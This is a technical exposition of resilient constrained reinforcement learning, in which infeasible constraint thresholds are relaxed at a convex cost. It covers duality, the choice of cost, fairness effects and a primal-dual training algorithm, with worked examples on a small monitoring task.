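For a fixed ξ, the best policy achieves a value of V*(ξ), so the joint problem is the same as maximising V*(ξ) − h(ξ) over ξ. This function is concave because V* is concave and h is convex. Choosing the thresholds is therefore a concave maximisation problem in m variables, even though the original problem is non-convex in the policy.

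In the monitoring task, Ding and colleagues use the cost h(ξ) = 0.1(ξ_1² + ξ_2²), and the solution can be found by hand. The smallest relaxation that makes the thresholds feasible is ξ ≈ (−2.85, −2.38). At that point, the formula for V* shows that lowering the first threshold further raises the reward by 1 per unit, while the marginal cost is 0.2 × 2.85 = 0.57. Loosening it is worthwhile until the marginal cost reaches 1, at ξ_1 = −5. Lowering the second threshold raises the reward by 1/1.2 = 0.83 per unit, which equals the marginal cost at ξ_2 = −4.17. The thresholds therefore fall from 7 and 9 to 2 and 4.83, and the reward rises from 0.33 at the smallest relaxation to 3.97. The objective, which is reward minus cost, improves from −1.05 to −0.26.

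### Where marginal gain meets marginal cost

Ding and colleagues call a relaxation ξ* at which these two margins balance a resilient equilibrium. The formal condition is

∇h(ξ*) ∈ ∂V*(ξ*).

Here ∂V*(ξ*) is the set of slopes of V* at ξ*, meaning all vectors p such that V*(ξ) ≤ V*(ξ*) + p·(ξ − ξ*) for every ξ in Ξ. Where V* has a derivative, the set contains only the gradient. V* and h both fall as ξ rises, so their slopes are negative or zero. With the signs reversed, the condition equates the reward gained from loosening the constraints slightly more with the resulting increase in h.

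An equilibrium solves the joint problem. If ∇h(ξ*) belongs to ∂V*(ξ*), then for every ξ in Ξ

V*(ξ) ≤ V*(ξ*) + ∇h(ξ*)·(ξ − ξ*), and

h(ξ) ≥ h(ξ*) + ∇h(ξ*)·(ξ − ξ*).

The first line is the definition of a slope, and the second holds because a convex function lies above its tangents. Subtracting the second from the first gives V*(ξ) − h(ξ) ≤ V*(ξ*) − h(ξ*), so no other relaxation does better. Conversely, any solution of the joint problem is an equilibrium, because zero must be a slope of the concave function V* − h at its maximum. Ding and colleagues prove this second direction, which is the one required for an algorithm because it means that solving the joint problem produces the equilibrium without computing V*.

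The definition uses a set of slopes because V* has corners. In a finite CMDP, V* is the value of a linear program whose thresholds vary, so it is piecewise linear, and at the edge of Ξ it drops to −∞. If the monitoring task's cost is doubled to 0.2(ξ_1² + ξ_2²), the marginal cost of the first shift is 1.14 at the smallest feasible relaxation, which exceeds the marginal reward of 1 from further loosening. Loosening less would be better, but tighter thresholds are infeasible, so the solution stays at the edge. There ∂V* contains (−1, −0.83) and every larger multiple of it, including ∇h = (−1.14, −0.95), so the equilibrium condition holds.

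### Existence, uniqueness and bounded multipliers

Calling the joint problem well-posed means that it has a solution, the optimal relaxation is unique if h is strictly convex, strong duality holds, and the optimal multipliers are bounded. None of these properties requires the nominal constraints to be feasible.

Ding and colleagues argue that a solution exists because V* − h is concave. Concavity alone is not quite enough, since a concave function can approach its upper limit without ever reaching it. The proof is easy to complete for a finite CMDP. The occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set, and so do the pairs of occupancy measure and relaxation that satisfy the constraints, so the continuous objective has a maximum. Their December 2023 preprint says that the state and action spaces are finite, but the published version omits the word "finite".

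If h is strictly convex, V* − h is strictly concave and only one relaxation can maximise it, but the optimal policy need not be unique. In the monitoring task, two very different policies are optimal for the joint problem, each with a reward of 3.97 and utilities of 2 and 4.83. Under one, the agent always goes from S0 to S2 and spends time at S1 only if it starts there, in which case it stays with probability 0.93 at each step. Under the other, it regularly visits S1 from S0 and leaves after a single step.

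Duality requires strict feasibility, which is hard to guarantee for nominal thresholds but almost automatic here. Take any policy π̄, evaluate its utilities, and set each threshold a distance c > 0 below what it achieves:

ξ̄_i = V_gi(π̄) − c.

The pair (π̄, ξ̄) then satisfies every constraint with margin c. The shifts must stay within their limits, and a small enough c makes this possible whenever the nominal thresholds are below 1/(1 − γ). For example, the policy in the monitoring task that goes from S0 to S1 and stays there collects utilities of 6.33 and 4.00. Lowering the thresholds to 4.33 and 2.00 therefore leaves a margin of 2, even though no policy comes close to meeting the nominal thresholds of 7 and 9.

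To prove strong duality, Ding and colleagues consider all combinations (z_0, z_1, …, z_m) for which some π and ξ give an objective V_r(π) − h(ξ) of at least z_0 and slacks V_gi(π) − ξ_i of at least z_i. These combinations form a convex set, by the same averaging argument as before. Write V*_h for the optimal value of the joint problem. The point (V*_h, 0, …, 0) lies on the boundary of the set, since otherwise some feasible pair would achieve a higher objective. A hyperplane therefore touches the set at that point, and its coefficients are non-negative. The coefficient on z_0 must be positive, because the strictly feasible pair gives a point whose other entries are all positive. Dividing through by it produces multipliers λ* ≥ 0 such that, for every π and ξ,

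V_r(π) − h(ξ) + Σ_i λ*_i (V_gi(π) − ξ_i) ≤ V*_h.

The left-hand side is the Lagrangian of the joint problem, so its maximum does not exceed V*_h and there is no duality gap.

Substituting the strictly feasible pair into this inequality bounds the multipliers:

Σ_i λ*_i ≤ [V*_h − V_r(π̄) + h(ξ̄)] / c.

In the monitoring example, with the original cost and a margin of 2, the bound is 2.51. The actual multipliers, 1 and 0.83, sum to 1.83. A user who has not yet solved the problem does not know V*_h, but can replace it with the largest possible reward, 10, which gives a bound of 7.6. The user now chooses the margin c, which was previously an unknown property of the environment. A larger c makes the denominator bigger, but has the drawback of also raising h(ξ̄).

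### The multiplier condition

The relaxation and the policy never appear in the same term of the Lagrangian, which one can rearrange as

L_h(π, ξ; λ) = [V_r(π) + Σ_i λ_i V_gi(π)] − [h(ξ) + Σ_i λ_i ξ_i].

For fixed multipliers, maximising over π is an ordinary MDP, just as without relaxation. Maximising over ξ is a separate problem that does not involve the environment at all. If the solution is not at the outer limits on ξ, the derivative of the second bracket must be zero, so at the optimum

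∇h(ξ*) + λ* = 0.

The multiplier on each constraint therefore equals the marginal cost of relaxing it. In the monitoring task, the marginal costs at ξ* = (−5, −4.17) are 1 and 0.83, the same as the multipliers.

Ding and colleagues also prove a converse that can be used to recognise an equilibrium. Suppose strong duality holds with thresholds fixed at some shift ξ̄, and λ is an optimal multiplier for that problem. The multiplier inequality for ordinary CMDPs, applied at ξ̄, gives V*(ξ) ≤ V*(ξ̄) − λ·(ξ − ξ̄), so −λ is one of the slopes in ∂V*(ξ̄). If ∇h(ξ̄) + λ = 0 as well, then ξ̄ is a resilient equilibrium. This result needs strong duality only at the relaxed thresholds, so it applies even when the nominal problem has no solution.

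For a quadratic cost h(ξ) = α Σ_i ξ_i², the condition becomes ξ_i = −λ_i/(2α), so each threshold moves in proportion to its multiplier. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same rule for supervised training. Its objective weights the squared slack by β/2, so the slack on each constraint is its multiplier divided by β.

Substituting this relaxation into the Lagrangian shows why the multipliers stop diverging. As long as ξ stays within its limits, the dual function of the joint problem is

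D_h(λ) = D(λ) + Σ_i λ_i² / (4α),

where D is the dual function of the nominal problem. On an infeasible problem D falls without limit, but no faster than linearly, so the quadratic term eventually outweighs it and D_h has a minimum. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which applies the same relaxation to prediction errors, describes this effect as regularising the dual function. With a single constraint, the minimum is where λ/(2α) equals the policy's shortfall from the nominal threshold. On the random CMDP with a best attainable utility of 5.56 and a threshold of 8, the shortfall is at least 2.44, so the multiplier settles at 4.88α or above instead of rising forever.

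### Two slips in the definition

The paper's formal definition of the resilient equilibrium mistakenly requires h to be concave. The paper introduces h as convex, and its proofs of existence, uniqueness and duality all use convexity. The December 2023 preprint contains the same mistake.

With a concave cost, the equilibrium condition can hold at the worst relaxation. Suppose that loosening a single threshold by x raises the reward by x, up to x = 10, at a cost of 4 ln(1 + x). The condition holds at x = 3, where the marginal gain and marginal cost are both 1. But there the reward has risen by 3 at a cost of 5.55, so the objective is −2.55, its lowest value between x = 0 and x = 10. Not relaxing gives 0, and relaxing by 10 gives 0.41.

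The definition also requires h to be non-increasing in each ξ_i, while the experiments use the quadratic cost α Σ_i ξ_i², which increases once ξ_i is positive. This mismatch is harmless because the solution always has ξ_i ≤ 0, where the quadratic is non-increasing. If some ξ_i were positive, resetting it to zero would loosen that constraint, so the same policy would still qualify, and the cost would fall. Under this cost, the method therefore never tightens a threshold, although Ding and colleagues describe relaxation as working in both directions.

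The function h(ξ) = α Σ_i min(ξ_i, 0)², which penalizes only loosening, would also satisfy the definition. But it is constant in ξ_i when ξ_i is positive, so it is not strictly convex. If a constraint had slack at its nominal threshold, every shift from zero up to the slack would give the same objective, and the relaxation would no longer be unique.

### From slack variables to reinforcement learning

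Adding slack to constraints is an old technique in convex programming. Interior-point methods need a starting point that satisfies the constraints, and a preliminary "phase one" solver finds one by adding slack to each constraint and driving it to zero. The soft-margin support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of data points, keeps the slack in its final solution. Its constraints require every training point to lie on the correct side of a boundary by some margin, which is impossible when the groups overlap, so each point gets its own slack and the objective includes a fixed penalty per unit of slack.

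Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, brought penalized slack into control engineering. They borrowed the word "resilience" from ecology, where it describes systems that survive a disruption by changing how they operate. Their controller chooses a plan before it knows which disturbance will occur, and each requirement gets a separate slack for each possible disturbance. The objective includes the expected penalty on the slacks, so a violation adds less to it if the disturbance that causes the violation is unlikely. At their "resilient equilibrium", the marginal improvement in performance equals the marginal penalty for violation, weighted by the probability density of the disturbance.

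In one simulation by Chamon and colleagues, a quadrotor must fly through a hallway that may be blocked by a box of unknown mass. A conventional robust plan, designed to meet all requirements with probability 0.9, reached the target area only when the box was light. The resilient plan exceeded the thrust limit to push a medium box almost into the target area, and with a heavy box it relaxed the target requirement instead. It also used extra thrust early in the flight because this improved performance. They note that only the robust plan is practical if the hardware sets the thrust limit. The equilibrium can relax even feasible requirements, which is reasonable when a requirement is a guess but not when it is a physical limit.

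That work assumes convexity in the decision variables, and its duality results also assume that some plan strictly satisfies the original requirements under every disturbance. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) extended the idea to supervised learning, where a model must minimise one average loss while keeping others below set limits, and dropped the second assumption. They require only that some model strictly satisfy the limits after a finite relaxation. They proved that a resilient equilibrium exists, is unique for strictly convex costs, and coincides with the solution of a joint problem over models and relaxations. Their proofs assume that the best attainable loss is a convex function of the relaxation, which is true for convex losses over a convex class of functions and in some non-convex cases.

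In reinforcement learning, the corresponding property is the concavity of V*, which Ding and colleagues prove rather than assume. Paternain and colleagues had already used occupancy measures to prove it for ordinary CMDPs. Given this concavity, existence and uniqueness follow much as they do for Hounie and colleagues. The duality proof and multiplier bound are specific to the joint problem, but they too use standard convex analysis. The harder new work was to show that learning algorithms reach the solution, because the problem is still non-convex in the policy and training must update the policy, the relaxation and the multipliers at the same time. Ding and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their two algorithms are the first for this setting with convergence proofs.

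## Choosing the cost of relaxation

The existence and duality results hold for a wide family of convex costs h, so the user still has to choose one. The choice affects which constraints are relaxed and by how much. On the monitoring task, a steep quadratic cost lowers the two thresholds by 2.85 and 2.38, while a steep linear cost lowers the first by 4.96 and leaves the second unchanged. Both costs are reasonable, but they suit different users, and the dual problem shows why their effects differ.

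### What the cost does to the multipliers

Write x_i = −ξ_i for the amount by which constraint i loosens, and treat h as a function of x. The relaxation enters the Lagrangian of the joint problem only through Σ_i λ_i x_i − h(x), so one can maximise over x first. That leaves a dual function in the multipliers alone:

D_h(λ) = D(λ) + h*(λ), where h*(λ) = max over x of Σ_i λ_i x_i − h(x).

D is the dual function of the nominal problem, as before, and h* is the convex conjugate of h. Loosening constraint i by one unit improves the Lagrangian by λ_i, so h* is the largest net gain from loosening the constraints at the current multipliers, after subtracting h.

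For the quadratic cost α Σ_i x_i², the maximum is at x_i = λ_i/(2α), and h* is the term Σ_i λ_i²/(4α) found in the previous section. A multiplier can take any value, but h* adds a penalty to the dual objective that grows with the square of the multiplier.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, use this elimination to fine-tune language models with a separate constraint on every training example. With a quadratic cost, they never have to compute the relaxations during training, because a quadratic penalty on the multipliers and a rescaling have the same effect. They considered the simpler approach of letting the model violate the constraint on a small fraction of inputs, but rejected it because it treats slight and enormous violations alike. A quadratic cost is a hundred times larger for a violation that is ten times as large.

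A linear cost charges c per unit of relaxation, so h(x) = c Σ_i x_i with x_i ≥ 0. Loosening constraint i by x_i then adds (λ_i − c) x_i to D. If λ_i is below c, the best choice is x_i = 0, so D_h equals D when every multiplier is below c. If λ_i is above c, x_i goes to its upper limit of 1/(1 − γ), and the added term grows with λ_i at the rate 1/(1 − γ). D cannot fall faster than that, because no policy misses a threshold by more than 1/(1 − γ), so raising the multiplier past c never lowers D_h. A linear cost therefore leaves the dual problem unchanged except that it caps every multiplier at c.

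Conversely, code that caps a multiplier during training in effect imposes a linear cost on relaxation, with slope equal to the cap. Bohez and colleagues capped multipliers for numerical reasons. Hounie and colleagues, in their 2023 work on supervised learning, mention earlier researchers who clipped any multiplier above a fixed value because a few constraints were too hard to satisfy.

### Linear costs are exact penalties

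One can also eliminate the relaxation from the original problem. With a linear cost, nobody would loosen a constraint further than the policy needs, so x_i equals the shortfall, and the joint problem becomes

maximise V_r(π) − c Σ_i max(0, b_i − V_i(π)).

This is a penalty method. Optimisers call the penalty exact because, for a large enough finite c, it gives the same solution as the constrained problem whenever the constraints are feasible. The proof takes one line. If λ* solves the dual of the nominal problem, then V*(ξ) ≤ V*(0) + Σ_i λ*_i x_i, and so

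V*(ξ) − c Σ_i x_i ≤ V*(0) − Σ_i (c − λ*_i) x_i.

When c exceeds every λ*_i, any loosening makes the objective worse.

Hounie and colleagues point out that a linear cost matches an ordinary fixed weighting of the objectives only if the solution has no slack in its constraints. If 1.1 times each utility is added to the reward in the monitoring task, the agent goes to S2 and stays there, because each step at S2 is worth 1.32. It collects a utility of 10.84 there, against a threshold of 9, and only 0.33 at S1. With the "max" in the penalty, utility beyond the threshold adds nothing to the objective, so the agent collects only 9 there and spends the rest of its time elsewhere. The max also gives the cost a kink at zero, so the cost doesn't meet Ding and colleagues' definition, which requires a continuous derivative. The cost is still convex, so the joint problem still has a solution, but the relaxation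 may no longer be unique.

Control engineers have long used exact penalties to keep controllers running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. A new data sample can change the constraints so that the planning problem has no solution, which leaves the controller without an action and stops it working. To prevent this, the paper adds slacks to the constraints on the state, with a linear penalty, and calls this a common approach in MPC. It does not relax constraints that involve only the controls.

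### What happens to feasible constraints

The two costs differ most when the agent can meet all the constraints without relaxing them. Suppose the thresholds in the monitoring task were 3 and 3.6, which the agent can meet by spending 3 units of time at each of S1 and S2, leaving 4 units for S0. The multipliers are then 1 and 0.83. A linear cost of 1.1 per unit, which exceeds both multipliers, leaves the thresholds unchanged. A quadratic cost with α = 1 lowers them by 0.50 and 0.42 and raises the reward from 4 to 4.85.

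A quadratic cost loosens every constraint with a positive multiplier, whether or not the constraints can all be met, because the first small step adds very little to the cost. For example, loosening the first threshold by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.01 but the cost by only 0.0001. Gaining 0.85 in reward by loosening the thresholds modestly may suit a user whose thresholds were guesses, but not one whose thresholds are contractual minimums.

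A larger α shrinks the unwanted loosening but never removes it. Hounie and colleagues prove that setting α above λ/(2ε) keeps every relaxation below a chosen tolerance ε, where λ is the largest multiplier after every threshold has been loosened by ε. This assumes that the problem is feasible at those thresholds. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 requires an α of about 10. They also prove that a small enough α brings the relaxations close to what the unconstrained solution would need, so one parameter covers the range from hard constraints to almost none.

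### The monitoring task for every α

With the original thresholds of 7 and 9, the monitoring task can be solved by hand for any α. The figures here are such a calculation, made from the task's definition, and not results of training. Balancing marginal gain against marginal cost, as before for α = 0.1, gives

x_1 = 1/(2α), x_2 = 1/(2.4α), and a reward of 0.847/α − 4.5.

These formulas hold while the reward lies between 0.33 and 4.91, the least and most time any policy spends at S0. This corresponds to α between about 0.090 and 0.175.

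| α | First threshold falls by | Second threshold falls by | Reward (time at S0) | λ_1 | λ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.55 | 4.63 | 4.91 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.09 | 5.55 | 4.63 | 4.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 4.17 | 3.47 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 2.85 | 2.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 2.85 | 2.38 | 0.33 | 5.70 | 4.75 |

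When α is below 0.09, the agent already returns to S0 at every opportunity. Further loosening would not increase the reward, so the relaxation stops growing and the multipliers shrink in proportion to α. When α is above 0.175, the thresholds are as tight as the dynamics allow, so the relaxation stays at its minimum and the multipliers rise in proportion to α. Between these values, the multipliers stay constant and only the relaxation changes.

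Ding and colleagues ran both of their algorithms on this task over a range of α and plotted the two relaxations. They report that one constraint relaxes more than the other, which agrees with the ratio of 1.2 to 1 in the table. They also describe the two extremes, an agent that always heads back to S0 and an agent that never does, and observe that α = 0.1 avoids both. The calculation confirms this, but it also shows that reducing α only from 0.10 to 0.09 produces the agent that always heads back to S0.

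So the whole trade-off takes place while α changes by a factor of less than two. A user who tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 would see one intermediate policy and might conclude that the method offers little choice. The range is narrow because the reward here is linear in the thresholds between the two extremes. In a larger problem, V* usually curves gradually as different constraints and routes start to matter, so the relaxation changes more gradually with α. The useful values of α also differ between problems. On the 10 × 10 grid version of the task, with the same nominal thresholds, Ding and colleagues used α = 0.08 and obtained a policy that balanced all three areas.

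### The same task with a linear cost

A linear cost of c per unit gives only three outcomes in the monitoring task, apart from ties at the boundaries between them:

| Cost per unit, c | First threshold falls by | Second threshold falls by | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.83 | 6.67 | 3.29 | 4.91 |
| 0.83 to 1 | 6.67 | 0 | 2.17 |
| above 1 | 4.96 | 0 | 0.46 |

Lowering the first threshold by one unit frees more time than lowering the second by one unit, and adds the same amount to the relaxation cost. The relaxation therefore lowers the first threshold first, and lowers the second only when lowering the first further would free no more time. When c is below 1, the agent is at S1 only if it starts there, and it leaves after one step. When c is above 1, the first threshold falls just far enough to make the second attainable. It has to fall by 4.96 rather than 4.83 because an agent that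 starts at S1 and must get to S2 spends time passing through S0.

Raising the weight on relaxing the first constraint also fails to produce a gradual compromise. If the weights are in the ratio 1.2 to 1, which gives a unit of time the same relaxation cost at both sites, and the first weight is above 1, a range of solutions is tied for best. The first threshold can fall by anything from 0.67 to 3.67, with the second making up the difference. A slight change in either weight then moves the solution to one end of the range or beyond.

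A user who wants feasible constraints left alone, but does not want one constraint to carry the whole burden, can add the two costs together:

h(x) = c Σ_i x_i + α Σ_i x_i², with x_i ≥ 0.

The marginal cost now starts at c rather than zero, so constraints with multipliers below c are not relaxed. It rises as a constraint is relaxed further, which spreads the relaxation across constraints. The conjugate is Σ_i max(0, λ_i − c)²/(4α), so the dual penalty applies only to multipliers above c, where the linear cost would have capped them. With c = 1.1 and α = 0.1, the thresholds in the monitoring task fall by 3.30 and 1.84. If the original thresholds had been 3 and 3.6, neither would have changed.

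### Who bears the loosening

When the constraints protect different people, the shape of h affects fairness. *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets a minimum average data rate for every user of a wireless network, with a slack that adapts during training. The slack grows for users in poor network conditions, as the theory predicts, because their constraints have the highest multipliers. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the users most likely to need it.

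Hounie and colleagues measured a similar effect in federated learning, where many clients train one model together without pooling their data. Each constraint required one client's loss to stay close to the average across clients. A quadratic cost loosened the constraints most for clients whose data had a larger share of examples from rare classes. The researchers ranked the 100 clients by accuracy under the resilient method and under a method with fixed thresholds, and compared clients of equal rank. On one version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy was higher under the resilient method at 92% of the ranks. No gain exceeded 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop was 23.3 points.

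They also tested costs built on different norms of the relaxation vector. The 1-norm adds up the relaxations, as a linear cost does. The 2-norm gives the quadratic cost, the 4-norm puts more weight on large relaxations, and the ∞-norm counts only the largest. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the first three gave mean accuracies of 93.3% to 93.4% and gaps of 46 to 51 points between the best and worst clients. The ∞-norm cut that gap to 28 points, but the mean fell to 92.7% and the spread among the middle half of the clients widened from 2.4 points to 3.8. This makes sense because, under the ∞-norm, once one constraint is relaxed, all the others can be relaxed by the same amount without raising the cost.

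The 1-norm and 2-norm performed similarly in the classifier experiments, while the linear and quadratic costs gave very different answers in the monitoring task, probably because the monitoring task has constant returns over most of its range. A classifier's average loss responds smoothly as one client's constraint loosens, with diminishing returns, so there is reason to spread the relaxation even under a linear cost. The classifier experiments are supervised learning, so they provide little evidence about how often CMDPs resemble either case.

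### Units and weights

Squaring and adding relaxations makes sense only if they are in comparable units. Suppose someone records the second utility of the monitoring task in hundredths, so that a step at S2 counts as 120 and the threshold is 900. The problem is the same, but with α = 0.1 the cost of loosening the second threshold by a given amount is 10,000 times higher. The second constraint hardly loosens, the first loosens by 5, and the reward drops from 3.97 to 0.50.

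Even a small change of units can reverse which constraint is relaxed more. If the second utility counts each step at S2 as 1 instead of 1.2, a steep quadratic cost reduces the required time at each site by 2.42 units. In the original units, the thresholds fall by 2.42 and 2.90, so the second constraint is now relaxed more than the first.

The usual cure is to divide each relaxation by a scale s_i and to attach a weight w_i for importance:

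h(x) = α Σ_i w_i (x_i/s_i)².

The nominal threshold is a natural scale when it is well away from zero, because x_i/s_i is then the fraction by which the constraint is relaxed. In the monitoring task with a large α, this scale lowers the first threshold by 2.25 (32%) and the second by 3.10 (34%). Fractions are meaningless for a threshold at or near zero, such as a limit on collisions. A better scale there is the range of utilities that policies can attain, from the utility of a policy trained on reward alone to the maximum found by the feasibility test. Constraints that are already alike, such as data rates for different users, need no scaling.

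Once the scales are set, the weights express priorities. At the equilibrium x_i = λ_i s_i²/(2α w_i), so doubling a weight halves the loosening as long as the multiplier stays the same. Near the edge of feasibility the multipliers do change, because loosening one constraint less requires loosening another more. With the original units and a large α, a weight of 4 on the first constraint changes the cuts to the two thresholds from 2.85 and 2.38 to 1.28 and 4.26.

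### Caps and hard constraints

A user who can tolerate only limited loosening can cap x_i. This needs no new theory, because the algorithms of Ding and colleagues already project the relaxation onto an allowed set after each step, and a cap makes that set smaller. With α = 0.1 and a cap of 3 on each constraint in the monitoring task, both relaxations stop at 3 and the reward is 1.00. The multipliers are still 1 and 0.83, above the marginal cost of 0.6, so the user can see that the caps are binding and how much reward the caps take away.

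Caps can also make the problem infeasible again. With a cap of 2 on each constraint, the thresholds would still require more time than the agent has, so the multipliers would diverge as before. One should therefore run the feasibility test with every threshold at its cap before training.

Hard constraints are the limiting case, in which the cap on relaxation is zero. They should be left out of h, since even a very steep quadratic cost allows a little relaxation. If the first threshold in the monitoring task had to remain at 7, the second would have to fall from 9 to 3.11, and the agent would spend only 0.41 units of time at S0. The hard constraints must be jointly feasible, because no choice of h for the remaining constraints can help if they are not. Chamon and colleagues accordingly present resilience as a complement to robust control, which may be the only sensible approach to critical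 requirements. Adding slack to a safety constraint keeps the optimiser running but does not make an unsafe state any safer.

### Sweeping α

Once the scales, weights and caps are set, only α remains to be chosen, and the simplest way to choose it is to try several values. A value of α is meaningful only within a particular problem, because α converts squared utility into reward. Hounie and colleagues varied α from 2 to 1,000 in the federated-learning experiments, while Ding and colleagues used values from 0.03 to 1 on their random CMDP. Both found that a higher α gives less relaxation.

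A good sweep starts by raising α until the relaxation stops shrinking or becomes negligible, and lowering it until the reward stops improving, then fills in the values between. In the monitoring task this would locate the range from 0.09 to 0.175, which a coarse grid nearly misses. Each value requires a full training run, though a policy trained for one α is a reasonable starting point for the next. Training can also be harder at very small and very large values, so an odd result at either end may come from the algorithm rather than the trade-off.

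For each α, no policy that meets the relaxed thresholds earns more reward than the exact solution. The multipliers give the rate at which reward falls for a small increase in each threshold. At α = 0.12, the reward is 2.56, the thresholds are 2.83 and 5.53, and further utility at S1 reduces reward at a rate of one unit per unit of utility. These figures are usually enough for the user to decide whether to move up or down the table.

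### Is the cost just another guess?

One objection is that relaxation replaces one guess with another. The user did not know the right thresholds and now has to supply a cost function, which is arguably harder. Constraints were supposed to spare the user from tuning penalty coefficients, but α is a penalty coefficient. Relaxation also does not end the search for thresholds. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* reports results for the best of six constraint levels, for both the resilient method and the ordinary one.

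The sceptic is right that the designer has to put the trade-off into h. Setting the coefficient for constraint i to λ_i/(2x_i) makes any chosen relaxed thresholds the equilibrium, provided V* has a derivative there and each loosened constraint has a positive multiplier. In the monitoring task, for example, coefficients of 0.167 and 0.083 give thresholds of 4 and 4. Choosing among all weighted quadratic costs is therefore as open a decision as choosing the thresholds directly.

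Still, a threshold set slightly too high can leave the problem with no solution, and the user cannot tell this from the threshold alone, whereas a bad α only makes the solution too strict or too lax. The solutions lie between two extremes, which the user can find by sweeping α. In the monitoring task, the first threshold falls by between 2.85 and 5.55, whatever the value of α. Some of these solutions are poor (at α = 1 the agent spends as little time at S0 as any policy can), but the user can see what is wrong and knows whether to raise or lower α.

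Relaxation also limits the damage from a bad threshold, though less than one might hope. If the first nominal threshold were 8 instead of 7, then with α = 0.1 it would still fall by 5, to 3 instead of 2, so the full error would remain and the reward would drop by 1. The method guarantees a limit on the error's effect on the objective, because each unit of error in a threshold changes the objective by about the multiplier, which equals a marginal cost that the user chose. In their federated-learning experiments, Hounie and colleagues found that the resilient method had smaller multipliers than the method with fixed thresholds at all three constraint levels they tried, from 0.002 to 0.2. Its results were therefore less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

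Sometimes h does not have to be guessed. If the reward is in money and a user who exceeds an energy allowance can buy more at a known tariff, h should be linear, with c equal to the tariff. A linear cost tends to put the whole relaxation on one constraint, but that is not a flaw here, because a buyer facing fixed prices should loosen whichever allowance returns the most per unit spent.

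## Training the policy and the relaxation together

The joint problem has a solution, but finding it requires adjusting a policy, a relaxation and a set of multipliers that all depend on one another. Ding and colleagues update all three in small steps. Their basic algorithm converges for some relaxation costs but oscillates for others, so they also give a version that adds a prediction step to damp the oscillation.

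### The basic algorithm

The resilient policy gradient primal-dual method (ResPG-PD) extends an existing method for ordinary CMDPs. It relies on the state-action value Q(s, a), the discounted total the agent collects if it takes action a in state s and follows the current policy from then on. The total here counts the combined reward r + Σ_i λ_i g_i, where g_i is the utility measured from its nominal threshold, as before. The algorithm starts with a policy that chooses uniformly at random, no relaxation and multipliers of zero. Each iteration then makes three updates:

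1. **Policy.** In every state, add ηQ(s, a) to the probability of each action a, and replace the result with the closest probability distribution.
2. **Relaxation.** Set ξ ← ξ + η(−∇h(ξ) − λ), and clip the result to the allowed range.
3. **Multipliers.** Set λ_i ← λ_i − η(V_gi(π) − ξ_i), and clip the result to lie between zero and an upper limit.

All three updates use the policy, relaxation and multipliers from the start of the iteration, with step size η. In the relaxation update, the multipliers lower the thresholds and the marginal cost raises them. These effects cancel when ∇h(ξ) + λ = 0, which is the equilibrium condition. The multiplier update compares each utility with the relaxed threshold, so a multiplier can stop rising even if no policy can meet the nominal threshold. The algorithm reduces to the ordinary primal-dual method if ξ is held at zero.

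Formally, ξ ranges over the set Ξ of attainable shifts, but clipping each ξ_i to [−1/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ)] is enough. The multipliers have an upper limit of 2C_h, twice the bound that follows from a strictly feasible policy and relaxation. This limit leaves room above the optimal multipliers, so it does not distort the solution as a tighter one would.

### Two iterations by hand

In an example problem with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, action A gives a reward of 1 and no utility, while action B gives a utility of 0.5 and no reward. If the agent chooses B with probability p, its reward value is 10(1 − p) and its utility value is 5p. The utility value therefore cannot exceed 5, so a threshold of 6 is infeasible.

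Lowering the threshold by one unit lets p fall by 0.2, which raises the reward by 2. With the cost h(ξ) = 0.5ξ², the marginal cost of a relaxation of size x is x, so the equilibrium is at ξ = −2, with a multiplier of 2. The agent then chooses B with probability 0.8 and receives a utility of 4 and a reward of 2.

The future looks the same after either action, so the Q values differ only by the immediate combined reward, which favours A by 1 − 0.5λ. With two actions, moving to the closest probability distribution splits this difference equally, and the policy update becomes

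p ← p − (η/2)(1 − 0.5λ),

with p clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Take η = 0.1 and start from p = 0.5, ξ = 0 and λ = 0.

In the first iteration, the multiplier is zero, so only the reward affects the policy update, and p falls to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The relaxation stays at zero, since both terms in its update are zero. The starting policy has a utility of 2.5, which is 3.5 below the threshold, so the multiplier rises to 0.35.

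In the second iteration, p falls by 0.05 × (1 − 0.175) to 0.409. The relaxation now responds to the multiplier and moves to −0.1 × 0.35 = −0.035. The policy with p = 0.45 has a utility of 2.25 and a shortfall of 3.75, so the multiplier rises to 0.725.

The policy moves in the wrong direction until the multiplier passes 2, on the sixth iteration. By then p is 0.34, far below the 0.8 it should reach, and the relaxation has only just begun to move.

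### A shortcut for quadratic costs

With the cost α Σ_i ξ_i², the algorithm does not need to store the relaxation at all. Substituting the best relaxation, ξ_i = −λ_i/(2α), into the multiplier update gives

λ_i ← max(0, (1 − η/(2α)) λ_i − η V_gi(π)).

This is the ordinary update on the nominal threshold, except that the multiplier first shrinks by the factor 1 − η/(2α). In the example, the factor is 0.9, and the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.35 and then to 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.375 = 0.69. The multiplier stops rising when the shrinkage cancels the increase, at 2α times the shortfall. A user can add this update to existing primal-dual code by changing one line, then compute the relaxed thresholds from the final multipliers.

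The shortcut needs η to be well below 2α. With α = 0.03 and η = 0.2, for instance, the factor would be −2.33 and the update would make no sense. Dividing instead of multiplying avoids the problem:

λ_i ← max(0, (λ_i − η V_gi(π)) / (1 + η/(2α))).

This version has the same resting point and is nearly identical for small steps, but its decay factor is positive for any step size.

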